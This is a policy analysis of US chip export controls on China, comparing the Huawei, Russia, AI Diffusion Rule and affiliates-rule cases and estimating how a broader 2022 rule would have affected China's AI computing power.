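The MATCH Act stalled for much of 2026. The House committee approved its version by 36 votes to 8 in April, but the defence bill that the House passed in July did not include it. The Senate's defence bill did include it, but in July that bill fell ten votes short of the 60 it needed to move forward. On 12 November, after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the chairmen of three House committees called for Congress to pass the act in the final defence bill. Eastland reports that Tim Scott, who chairs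 the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the leaders needed on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing at which senators questioned Huang. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill.

The Dutch government has opposed the MATCH Act more and more openly. In late September Prime Minister Rob Jetten was confident of reaching a workable agreement with Washington. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that by mid-November his government had formally rejected the bill, calling its reach into other countries "unacceptable". On 25 November, during a visit to Beijing, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters that the Dutch were focused on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed". On 4 December Jetten called the bill unnecessary, given the rules and agreements already in place, and promised to write to Congress,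 according to VietnamPlus' *Châu Âu lo ngại tác động từ dự luật của Mỹ*.

The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also objected, saying that allies should settle export controls through discussion. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a Taiwanese news article by 葉 (2026), reports that when European officials raised the matter with the White House, it told them only that the bill was Congress's initiative. The Japanese government has said much less in public, although the bill would affect Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon.

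Much of the Dutch objection is about money. Chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest, according to Michael Baumgartner, who introduced the House bill. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, has warned that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. ASML expects China to provide only about 20 percent of its revenue this year, so his figure presumably includes lost sales of machines that Chinese companies wouldn't buy if nobody could repair them. Under the softened final bill, the loss would depend on how many servicing licences Washington grants.

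The Dutch had less to lose in 2022, when Chinese companies accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales, compared with 40 percent in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. The Netherlands had also not yet been through nearly two years of tariff disputes with the United States. It would probably have resisted a broader rule less strongly than its current opposition suggests. But the Dutch government also had less reason to agree in 2022. When Klever extended the controls in 2024, she pointed to technological advances that had made exports of the 1970i and 1980i more of a security risk. By then, SMIC had also shown that it could use immersion machines to make 7 nm chips in commercial quantities.

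## What happened when Washington did write broad rules?

Washington has issued at least four broad sets of export controls since 2019. The controls on Huawei and the 2022 joint controls on Russia remain in force, but officials abandoned the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and suspended the affiliates rule issued the same year.

| | Huawei, 2019–2020 | Russia, 2022 | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Affiliates rule, 2025 |
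|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One company; from 2020, almost all advanced chips | One country; a wide range of goods | AI chips for the whole world, and some AI models | Companies at least half owned by listed firms |
| Notice | 120 days for the May 2020 rule | Threats since late 2021, then quick enforcement | Four months | None, but 60-day exemptions for some |
| Allied support | No joint rule, but Taiwan's TSMC complied | Twelve jurisdictions, counting the EU as one | Allies protested | The United States acted alone |
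| Response | Huawei stockpiled and turned to Chinese chips | Russia bought through China and Hong Kong | Companies lobbied against it | China restricted rare earths ten days later |
| Did it last? | Yes | Yes | No | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

None of these combined chips, memory, tools, parts and services for China in one rule, so each is only a partial guide to what such a rule would have done in 2022.

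### Huawei

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but the listing had large gaps. American companies could keep supplying Huawei from plants abroad, and TSMC could keep making the chips Huawei designed. Washington also softened the rule within days, giving 90 days of relief to some American carriers because they relied on Huawei for spare parts and software updates. Fortune (2019) reported that some officials had been reluctant to act because President Trump had reversed similar measures against ZTE the year before.

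Huawei had already started stockpiling in late 2018, just after Canada arrested its chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, according to Thurrott's *Huawei’s Plan for the U.S. Blacklisting*. Notebookcheck reported that it held six to twelve months' supply of key parts around the time of the listing. A year later it had one and a half to two years' supply of Intel's server processors and Xilinx's programmable chips, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020). Both figures come from people who spoke anonymously to Nikkei, and the figures may not cover the same parts. If they are roughly comparable, Huawei about doubled its reserve in the year between the weak rule and the strong one.

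BIS issued the strong rule on 15 May 2020. It applied the foreign direct product rule to chips of Huawei's own design but allowed factories 120 days to deliver orders they had already accepted, Fortune (2020) reported. That delay can't explain Huawei's two-year reserve of American chips, because Nikkei reported the reserve on 28 May, only 13 days after the announcement.

The delay did help Huawei with its own chips. In late 2019 TSMC began making more of Huawei's Tiangang chip, the most important part of its 5G base stations, and shipped more than two million before the September 2020 cut-off, according to a Bloomberg article on TechCentral. At one point the orders were so large that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand.

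The stockpile kept Huawei's base-station business going. In June 2020, people familiar with the matter expected some of its telecom chips to run out by early 2021, according to the Taipei Times (2020). By October, Huawei was telling Chinese phone operators that it had enough parts for 2021 and beyond. It had to use some weaker Chinese components, though, and promised to help operators pay for the extra electricity its stations would use.

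The stockpile did not sustain Huawei's phone business, because a phone maker needs tens of millions of processors a year and customers expect a better one each time. In August 2020 BIS also stopped other companies from selling Huawei ready-made chips without a licence, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this finally crippled the phone business. Washington still made exceptions. That September it reportedly licensed Intel and AMD to keep selling to Huawei (Fortune, 2021), and Huawei's main phones of 2021 used a non-5G version of a Qualcomm chip, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%*.

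Huawei shipped 35 million phones in 2021, 81.6 percent fewer than in 2020, Gizmochina reported. That exaggerates the damage, because Huawei had sold its cheaper brand, Honor, in between. Including the roughly 40 million phones that Honor sold in 2021, the fall was about 60 percent. The chip ban was also not the only cause, since Google had withdrawn its apps from new Huawei phones after the 2019 listing. Huawei's phone shipments outside China fell 41 percent in the last quarter of 2020, according to Fortune (2021). The stockpile also helped cut Huawei's cash flow by 61.5 percent in 2020, to $5.4 billion.

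Huawei's phone business recovered after SMIC began making 7 nm processors for it in 2023. Huawei shipped 11.7 million phones in China in the first quarter of 2024, 70 percent more than a year earlier (Lim, 2024). In the third quarter of 2026 it led the Chinese market with a 21.1 percent share, according to IDC figures in ITHome's *IDC 称 2026Q3 中国智能手机出货跌 15.4%* (2026). The 2020 rules therefore did severe damage for about three years. They covered nearly every advanced chip that Huawei could buy abroad, but SMIC could still buy many of the tools it needed to make replacements.

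Of the four cases, the Huawei controls most resemble the broad chip rule that Washington could have written in 2022. They involved the same country, similar goods and the same legal tool. The phone business also resembles AI development, since both need large numbers of new chips each year, which makes stockpiles less useful. The controls worked largely because one foreign manufacturer complied, and they have lasted through two changes of president.

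But Huawei was one company. Chinese customers could buy phones from Xiaomi, Oppo or Honor instead, so China lost much less than Huawei did. A country-wide rule would leave Chinese buyers fewer alternatives and give Beijing a stronger reason to respond.

### Russia

The controls on Russia were the widest of the four and had the most support. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, twelve jurisdictions restricted exports of chips, machine tools and many other industrial goods. They later drew up a list of 50 types of goods that Russia's arms industry needed most.

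Russia had some warning, because Western governments had been threatening sanctions since late 2021. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that Russia's imports from the Netherlands of the most sensitive group of goods, mainly microchips, rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December. The extra purchases that month equalled about two months of normal buying, far less than Huawei's reserve.

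Russia's imports of the 50 goods quickly fell to well under half their pre-invasion level, then partly recovered as Russia found new suppliers. According to a Kyiv School of Economics study that Harrell cited, Russia's imports of battlefield goods in late 2023 were still about 10 percent below their pre-invasion level, and imports of critical components were about 29 percent below.

Newer estimates disagree about how well the controls worked. Russia stopped publishing detailed customs figures, so Risinger and colleagues used the sales its trading partners reported. By that measure, imports of the 50 goods fell by more than half for an extended period. *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (Kyiv School of Economics, October 2026), from the same institute, compares those reports with records of individual shipments and concludes that imports in 2023 may have matched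 or exceeded pre-war levels before declining in 2024. Hong Kong's reported exports of these goods to Russia had more than halved since the invasion, but actual exports may have doubled.

Microchips were the only group in which estimated imports consistently stayed above the pre-war level. That is a bad sign for any rule on chips, but the chips in Russian weapons are often small, cheap and easy to resell. A Chinese company training a large AI model needs thousands of expensive processors, and a chipmaking tool can fill a room. Smugglers do move AI chips, but supplying a whole factory or data centre unnoticed would be much harder.

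The controls also made Russia pay more. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) estimated in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that by 2025 Chinese sellers were charging Russia about 300 percent more than their other customers. That estimate depends heavily on how goods of very different value are grouped, and Russia had already paid a smaller premium before the war. Compared with world prices, the premium Russia paid across all suppliers was below 50 percent for most of the war. Computer-controlled machine tools are the only group of goods whose reported imports have risen since 2022, and Russia has had to buy them from China at a premium that reached nearly 300 percent.

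China was the main weakness because it did not join the controls. Its share of Russia's imports of the 50 goods rose from 25–30 percent before the war to at least 75 percent, or to 50–70 percent if the shipment records are right. *China's Support for Russia* (Deryugina and Shepotylo, 2026) describes China as the main source of goods that Russia's arms industry can no longer buy in the West. Some of these goods originally came from Western companies. Of 2,800 foreign components that experts recovered from Russian weapons, Western companies had supplied 95 percent and Chinese companies about 4 percent, according to the study that Harrell cited. Harrell thinks Western companies made many of them in other countries, including China, and lost track of them once middlemen had them.

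Weak enforcement at home contributed too. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) found that the EU had largely stopped direct exports of the goods Russia's military needs most. But countries enforced the rules differently, so an exporter could look for the most lenient member state.

Threats against middlemen sometimes worked quickly. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. India's exports to Russia of a group of goods that includes electronic components and cameras still grew from $1–10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks in July, and by September the exports had fallen to $7 million, according to Risinger and colleagues. Harrell has proposed similar sanctions on foreign companies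 that sell advanced chips or chipmaking tools to China.

A joint rule like the one on Russia might have worked better against China for the most advanced goods, because nobody outside the coalition could supply China with immersion lithography machines or large volumes of HBM. It would have worked less well for simpler tools and older chips, which China can increasingly make itself.

The politics were also very different. Russia had bought an almost negligible share of the coalition's exports of the 50 goods, so most members gave up little by joining, while China was one of their largest customers. The members joined in response to an invasion, and China had done nothing comparable by October 2022. The Russia case is therefore better evidence of what a broad joint rule can do than of whether allies would have agreed to one against China.

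### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule divided the world into three groups, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, an article on Mondaq, a website for law firms. Close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, China and 24 other embargoed destinations could buy effectively none, and every other country could buy up to a limit. The rule also introduced the first American export controls on the weights of AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

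The rule gave opponents an opportunity because it put limits on many countries that Washington had no quarrel with and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Several leading American AI and technology companies criticised it for holding back American business, though others supported it. Allied governments also protested. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, as were American executives seeking to expand their AI investments, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025).

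No one can know whether the rule would have kept chips from reaching China through other countries, because no company ever had to follow its licensing system. The case shows only that such a rule is hard to sustain politically. Its late timing clearly hurt it, since a new president could drop it without hurting companies that had already adjusted. But he would probably have dropped it even if it had come earlier, because so many countries and companies objected.

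Replacing it took another 18 months. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have tied requirements to the size of each buyer's data centres and made the largest buyers invest in the United States. It withdrew the draft in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

The November 2026 rule on remote access formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but Morrison Foerster notes that it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It also extended licence requirements to five more countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) treats it as a partial revival of the Diffusion Rule.

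BIS described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Treasury officials had been the most vocal opponents of strict chip controls in 2021, so the balance between departments can change a great deal within five years.

The AI Diffusion Rule covered the same goods as a broad 2022 rule would have, but it was broad in the number of countries it covered. A rule on chips, memory and tools for China would not have needed limits on friendly countries, so the failure of the AI Diffusion Rule is little evidence against such a rule. The failure is more relevant to rented computing, because officials would probably have met the same opposition in 2022 if they had tried to stop Chinese companies from using chips abroad by licensing chip sales to the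 whole world. The November 2026 rule avoids much of that opposition by concentrating on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

### The affiliates rule and China's rare earths

The affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 was meant to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries that BIS had not named. Liu (2025) writes in *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* that the rule could have affected tens of thousands of companies. It took effect at once, with 60-day exemptions for some.

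Even a rule this broad would have missed some ways around the list. Liu cites Honor as an example of the problem, but Huawei had sold Honor to a consortium that included the Chinese government. An ownership test would not catch a company that a listed firm no longer owned, unless other listed firms held at least half of it.

China responded on 9 October with new controls on rare earths, lithium batteries and very hard industrial materials. Its commerce ministry presented them partly as an answer to the affiliates rule, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025). The controls closely copied American methods, including a similar 50 percent ownership test. They also applied to some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25 percent.

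Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). He then met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October, and both sides agreed to suspend their new controls for a year from 10 November. Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) calls the American suspension one of the administration's key concessions. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that the suspension applied to affiliates of listed companies from every country, so a trade deal with China also relaxed the rules for Russian affiliates.

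On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the one-year suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027, when the trade truce also expires. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the rule is unchanged and will come back into force automatically unless BIS acts again. China extended its pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls to the same date, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

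China had used minerals against narrower American measures too. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for new BIS controls on chips and chipmaking tools, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs worldwide, China restricted seven rare earths. Tightening controls in small steps did not protect the United States from retaliation, and each new round gave Beijing another occasion for it.

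The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that by late 2026 the two governments had an unwritten bargain in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep supplying minerals. The November 2026 rule on remote access broke that bargain, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

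A week later, however, China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January 2027. It kept its general licence requirements and its ban on sales to American military users. Beijing may have been waiting for Xi's meeting with Trump in December, so it is too early to conclude that China has accepted the rule.

The affiliates rule affected China, but it covered far more industries than a rule on AI computing would. It could have stopped a supplier of ordinary industrial goods from selling to a drone maker's subsidiary, for example. It is still relevant to the chip controls because China used its control of rare earths to get the affiliates rule suspended within six weeks, and could do the same to a narrower rule if it objected strongly enough.

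### Which rules overreached?

The number of products a rule covers does not seem to decide whether it lasts. The Russia controls covered the most goods and are still in force, while the AI Diffusion Rule covered a short list of products and collapsed. The AI Diffusion Rule restricted too many friendly countries without allied support to make up for it. The main problem with the affiliates rule was that it covered too many buyers, given China's ability to retaliate against the United States.

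The coalition behind the Russia controls was large, but China stayed outside it and sold Russia much of what the members would not, which weakened the controls without ending them. The Huawei controls had no formal coalition, yet they worked for several years because Huawei depended on TSMC for its best chips. A broad rule needs the cooperation of whoever makes the goods that the target cannot replace. For Huawei that was mainly TSMC, but for chipmaking tools it would have been several companies in three countries.

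The AI Diffusion Rule was the only broad rule that ended because of a change of government. Trump issued the affiliates rule and later suspended it himself. Biden kept Trump's controls on Huawei, and Trump kept most of Biden's chip controls when he returned to office, though he allowed licensed sales of the H20 and later the H200. A comprehensive upfront control from 2022 would therefore probably still be in force, but a president could have licensed sales of much of what it restricted without changing the list of controlled goods.

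These cases suggest that a rule survives when those it hurts have little leverage over Washington. Russia and Huawei had little. American companies and allied governments could lobby against the AI Diffusion Rule, and China could withhold rare earths in response to the affiliates rule. But four cases are too few to test this explanation, and it is easy to find a pattern after the fact.

It also leaves open how China would have answered a broader rule in 2022. China already dominated the supply of rare earths, so it could have restricted them then. But it did not stop mineral exports in response to the October 2022 rule, and it did not limit gallium and germanium until 2023. By October 2025, China had been through months of rising tariffs and had seen that withholding rare earths could win concessions, as it had that July when the United States lifted its software restrictions.

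## What would a single broad rule in 2022 plausibly have achieved?

A single broad rule in October 2022 would probably have cut China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 by between an eighth and a little over half. The range is wide because nobody knows how many chips smugglers would have brought in to replace the missing ones, or how strictly Washington would have limited the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A broad rule on chipmaking tools would have had most of its effect later.

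### Three versions of the rule

Suppose the rule had restricted AI chips, HBM, chipmaking tools, parts, servicing and large-scale remote access for the whole of China, with as little notice as the real rule gave. It could have taken at least three forms:

- An American-company rule would have covered only what American companies sell and what US persons do. Nvidia's chips count, although TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and so do the machines that American toolmakers build in Malaysia or Singapore.
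- A long-arm rule would have added foreign goods, such as Samsung's memory and ASML's lithography machines, through the foreign direct product rule and without the consent of the governments concerned.
- A joint rule would have covered the same goods with the consent of the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments, which would have enforced it under their own laws and kept their own engineers out of advanced Chinese factories.

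The actual rule covered foreign-made AI chips, but its controls on chipmaking tools applied mostly to American companies. A joint rule with the Netherlands and Japan was not a real option in October 2022, since the two governments did not agree to even much weaker controls until January 2023, so it is best treated as an upper limit on what a single broad rule could have achieved. A US rule that also covered foreign-made tools was legally possible, and both governments would probably have tolerated it.

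| Gap | Narrowest version that would have closed most of it | Could officials have known in 2022? | What would have offset the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant chips | American-company rule, if it had also covered any chip packaged with HBM | Yes for the A800 and H800, less clearly for the H20 | Smuggling, A100s already in China, Chinese chips |
| HBM | Long-arm rule | Yes, though nobody seems to have pressed for it | Smuggled HBM, slower Chinese memory |
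| Contract manufacturing | Long-arm rule that made manufacturers check their customers | Yes, the ban on supplying Huawei was two years old | New shell companies, processors from SMIC |
| Tools | Long-arm rule for most new sales, joint rule for nearly all | Yes, Khan had proposed much of it in 2021 | Machines already in China, second-hand parts, Chinese tools |
| Parts and servicing | Long-arm rule for parts and software, joint rule for engineers | Yes, the 2022 rule already limited American engineers | Stocks of parts, local engineers |
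| Remote access | American-company rule, because most chips worth renting are American | Yes, Khan had described it in January 2021 | Middlemen, small providers, lobbying by cloud companies |

Dropping the 2022 rule's connection-speed condition would have stopped the A800 and H800, but not the H20, which has only half the computing power that the 2022 limit allowed. A licence requirement for any chip packaged with HBM would have caught all three. It would also have left gaming cards alone because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, Nvidia's desktop cards use a cheaper kind of memory. Nvidia could then have designed a data-centre chip around that cheaper memory, but it would have been much slower.

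A rule that covered only American companies might have done some harm in the case of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It would have stopped sales by Micron, the smallest of the three suppliers, but left Samsung and SK Hynix free to supply Huawei just as Nvidia lost its Chinese customers.

### What a million H20s are worth

The H20 is the easiest gap to measure. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, compared with about 15,800 for an H100, so a million H20s have the processing power of about 150,000 H100s.

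ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives almost the same ratio. It estimates that China bought about 1,495,000 H20s, equal to about 224,000 H100s, or 0.1496 H100s per H20. It compares the chips by operations per second on 8-bit numbers instead of TPP, but both ratios come from Nvidia's specifications, so their agreement checks only the arithmetic, not the chip's actual performance.

Processing power understates how useful the H20 is for running models. To write each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's stored numbers from memory. An H20's memory supplies about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read a 70-gigabyte model 57 times a second. An H100's memory supplies 3,350 gigabytes a second, enough to read the same model 48 times. Measured by memory speed, a million H20s are equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, eight times as many as when measured by processing power.

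The true value lies between 150,000 and 1.2 million, depending on the workload. A data centre answers many users at once, so each read of the model from memory serves a whole batch and processing power matters more. Processing a long question also depends mainly on computing power, while writing the answer depends mainly on memory speed. Memory speed has become the scarcer of the two. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit computing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory speed took more than three years to double.

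Closing this gap would have cost Nvidia a lot of sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) values China's H20 purchases at almost $18 billion, or about $12,000 a chip, though Nvidia could have made up some of that elsewhere during the shortage.

### How that compares with China's total

ChinaTalk estimates that China can use AI chips equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The table breaks down the total.

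| Source of chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Bought legally before the October 2022 rule | 63,000 |
| Compliant chips bought since (A800, H800, H20 and an AMD chip) | 400,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

A second ChinaTalk analyst also arrived at about 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing power China's models need. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk considers the figure accurate only to within a factor of ten.

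Other estimates are lower mainly because they count fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but this leaves out smuggled and rented chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. A broader rule would therefore have widened a gap that was already large.

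A million H20s amount to about 5 percent of ChinaTalk's total, all 1.5 million to about 8 percent, and all the compliant chips together to about 14 percent. If a broad rule had only stopped these sales, it would have reduced China's total processing power modestly and its capacity for running models by more.

The 14 percent figure may also overstate the H800s' contribution. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that American restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same result. Allen interprets this as the penalty for training on H800s instead of H100s. If so, the 116,000 H800s that China bought were equivalent to only 29,000 to 58,000 H100s for training. Liang has an interest in stressing the handicap, and DeepSeek's engineers worked around part of it, so a number near 58,000 seems more likely.

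### Huawei's chips

A broad rule could have achieved much more on memory than the real one did. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C, together equal to about 700,000 H100s. That total may be too high, because ChinaTalk's figures imply that a 910C equals 77 percent of an H100, while *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, rates it at 60 percent. Using CFR's rating would lower the total by about 110,000 H100 equivalents.

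Huawei made far more chips than American officials expected. In 2025 they estimated that it could produce at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 in 2025, and the research firm IDC puts its shipments at about 812,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Some of the difference is probably because Huawei was using up processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung, which the officials may not have counted.

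Blocking TSMC's processors probably would not have been enough, because SMIC could have replaced many of them. The Ascend chips in ChinaTalk's count needed about 1.9 million computing dies, one for each 910B and two for each 910C. TSMC had made nearly three million for Sophgo, enough to cover all of them. The CSIS estimate of Huawei's potential output, which assumes that only a fifth of the dies work, implies about 16 good dies per wafer. At that rate, SMIC would have needed about 119,000 wafers to make 1.9 million dies, or 5,000 a month for two years. It had the capacity by the end of 2024, when it was making tens of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month, though it would have had to make fewer phone processors and could not have started at full speed.

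SemiAnalysis reached a similar view in 2025. It estimated that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 advanced wafers a month, less than half the number it expected SMIC to be able to process by the end of that year.

No Chinese company, including SMIC, had a substitute for HBM. A long-arm rule on HBM in October 2022 would have come almost two years before Huawei's heavy buying and left the company with little more than it needed for its products at the time.

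The stockpile still matters in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and to use up its stock of foreign memory. About 430,000 of those chips are 910Cs built with the remaining Samsung HBM and with HBM smuggled in during 2025. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, these are equivalent to about 330,000 H100s, more than a third of Huawei's output.

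But Huawei has already shown how it would have adapted. Half of its chips this year, about 750,000, are 950PRs, which probably use slower, cheaper memory from CXMT. The 950PR has half the memory speed of a 910C, so Huawei sells it for processing questions rather than writing answers. If Washington had blocked HBM in 2022, Huawei would presumably have designed such a chip sooner. It would still have had chips, though fewer and weaker ones.

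### What smugglers would have given back

Smuggling is the biggest reason to discount these gains. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China, about 282,000 H100 equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of the total. That gave 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of illegal sellers inside China by their likely yearly sales, which gave 700,000.

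The total depends heavily on how much smuggling is assumed to go undiscovered, an assumption that comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators find only a tenth of smuggled chips, the total is far higher. ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 assumes that smugglers carried fewer of Nvidia's newest chips. Customs records suggest that both estimates are at least roughly the right size. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China, according to Epoch AI.

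The effect of a broad rule would have depended on how much extra smuggling it caused. The H20 ban of 2025 is the best evidence, because it removed a legal chip for about three months. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China illegally during that time. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s. By comparison, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in late April 2025, before the ban took effect that month. That was about 380,000 chips at the average price, equivalent to 57,000 H100s.

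The smuggled chips had about three-quarters of the processing power of the H20s that China could no longer buy. That overstates how much smugglers replaced, because many of the same chips would have come in without the ban, and it leaves out memory. Even if all 24,000 smuggled chips had been as good as Nvidia's B300, their total memory speed would have been only about an eighth of that of 380,000 H20s. Smugglers can replace a good deal of lost training capacity with a few excellent chips, but replacing cheap chips in bulk is much harder.

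A broad rule in 2022 would have given smugglers a reason to start earlier. ChinaTalk thinks they moved few chips before 2024, since Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until late 2023. But smugglers would have found fewer chips to buy, because Nvidia's best chips were scarce everywhere in 2023 and a buyer who needed thousands would have been competing with the largest American companies.

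Smuggled chips are also harder to use. Nvidia does not service them, and ChinaTalk is unsure how many work together in large clusters. But BIS had a small staff and modest penalties in 2022, and a broader rule would have given the same staff more to police. It seems reasonable to assume that smuggling and other substitutes would have replaced a quarter to a half of the processing power that a broad chip rule took away, and the higher figure is more likely if Washington had added no enforcement money.

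### Tools and the years after 2025

A broad rule on tools could not have stopped SMIC from making 7 nm chips, because SMIC was already making them by July 2022. The rule might have limited how many machines SMIC had. By one estimate, the number of advanced lithography machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, so at least half of them arrived more than a year after the 2022 rule. A US rule that covered foreign-made tools, and that ASML obeyed, would have kept those machines out.

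Even so, the machines China already had would probably have been enough for Huawei's AI chips, which need only a modest number of wafers. Chinese factories were also upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand components and outside engineers, well enough to keep making 7 nm chips, according to a December 2025 Financial Times report cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP.

The committee argues that controls on tools worked where governments applied them "early and broadly", citing EUV lithography. SMIC had reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, and Allen thinks Chinese chipmakers might be at or near parity with the world's best if the sale had gone through. This is good evidence that an early ban can hold a company back for years, but weaker evidence for banning everything else at the same time, because EUV was unusually easy to control, with a single supplier and no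 machines yet in China.

Tool controls might have mattered most for memory. CXMT was a weak company in 2022 and grew by buying foreign tools that the rules allowed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. If foreign toolmakers had stopped supplying CXMT in 2022, that growth would probably have come later. A broad rule could therefore have had more effect on Huawei's output in 2028 than on China's total in 2025, though nobody has the data to estimate how much more. By 2025, a joint rule with the Netherlands and Japan would have achieved little more for AI chips than a long-arm rule, but it could have kept Dutch and Japanese engineers out of the memory factories that are now expanding.

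A rule covering only American companies would have done much less to limit China's access to chipmaking tools, because Tokyo Electron and other foreign firms could have made many of the sales. It would also have given CXMT and SMIC the same warning.

### Earlier substitution, retaliation and reversal

A broader rule would have sent Chinese buyers to Chinese suppliers sooner. Before the controls, Nvidia accounted for about 90 percent of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. By 2025, Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China, by IDC's count.

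Huawei had the design skill to take more of those customers in 2023, but it didn't have enough chips. Allen points out that it launched a 7 nm AI chip in 2019, a year before Nvidia's first one, and lost it when the 2020 controls cut Huawei off from TSMC. So a rule that blocked only Nvidia's chips would have helped Huawei, while a rule that also blocked HBM would have created a lot of demand that Huawei could not meet.

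Chinese retaliation and a policy reversal in Washington could have undone some of the gains. China began restricting gallium and germanium exports in 2023, and a harsher rule might have led it to do so sooner. A president could also have licensed sales of restricted chips, as Trump later did with the H20 and H200.

Putting many controls into one rule makes them easier to lose in a single decision, even by accident. David Feith, a former official in both Trump administrations, described a recent case to a Senate committee (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). The Biden administration had moved its existing limits on chip sales to Chinese companies abroad into the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule without replacing it. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore could then apparently buy servers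 full of Blackwells, Nvidia's best chips at the time, until BIS issued guidance in May 2026.

### Chinese AI models

DeepSeek is the usual example of how a gap in the rules helped Chinese AI. It reportedly trained a strong model on a few thousand H800s, which a better rule in 2022 would have kept out of China. However, DeepSeek might still have built the model without those chips.

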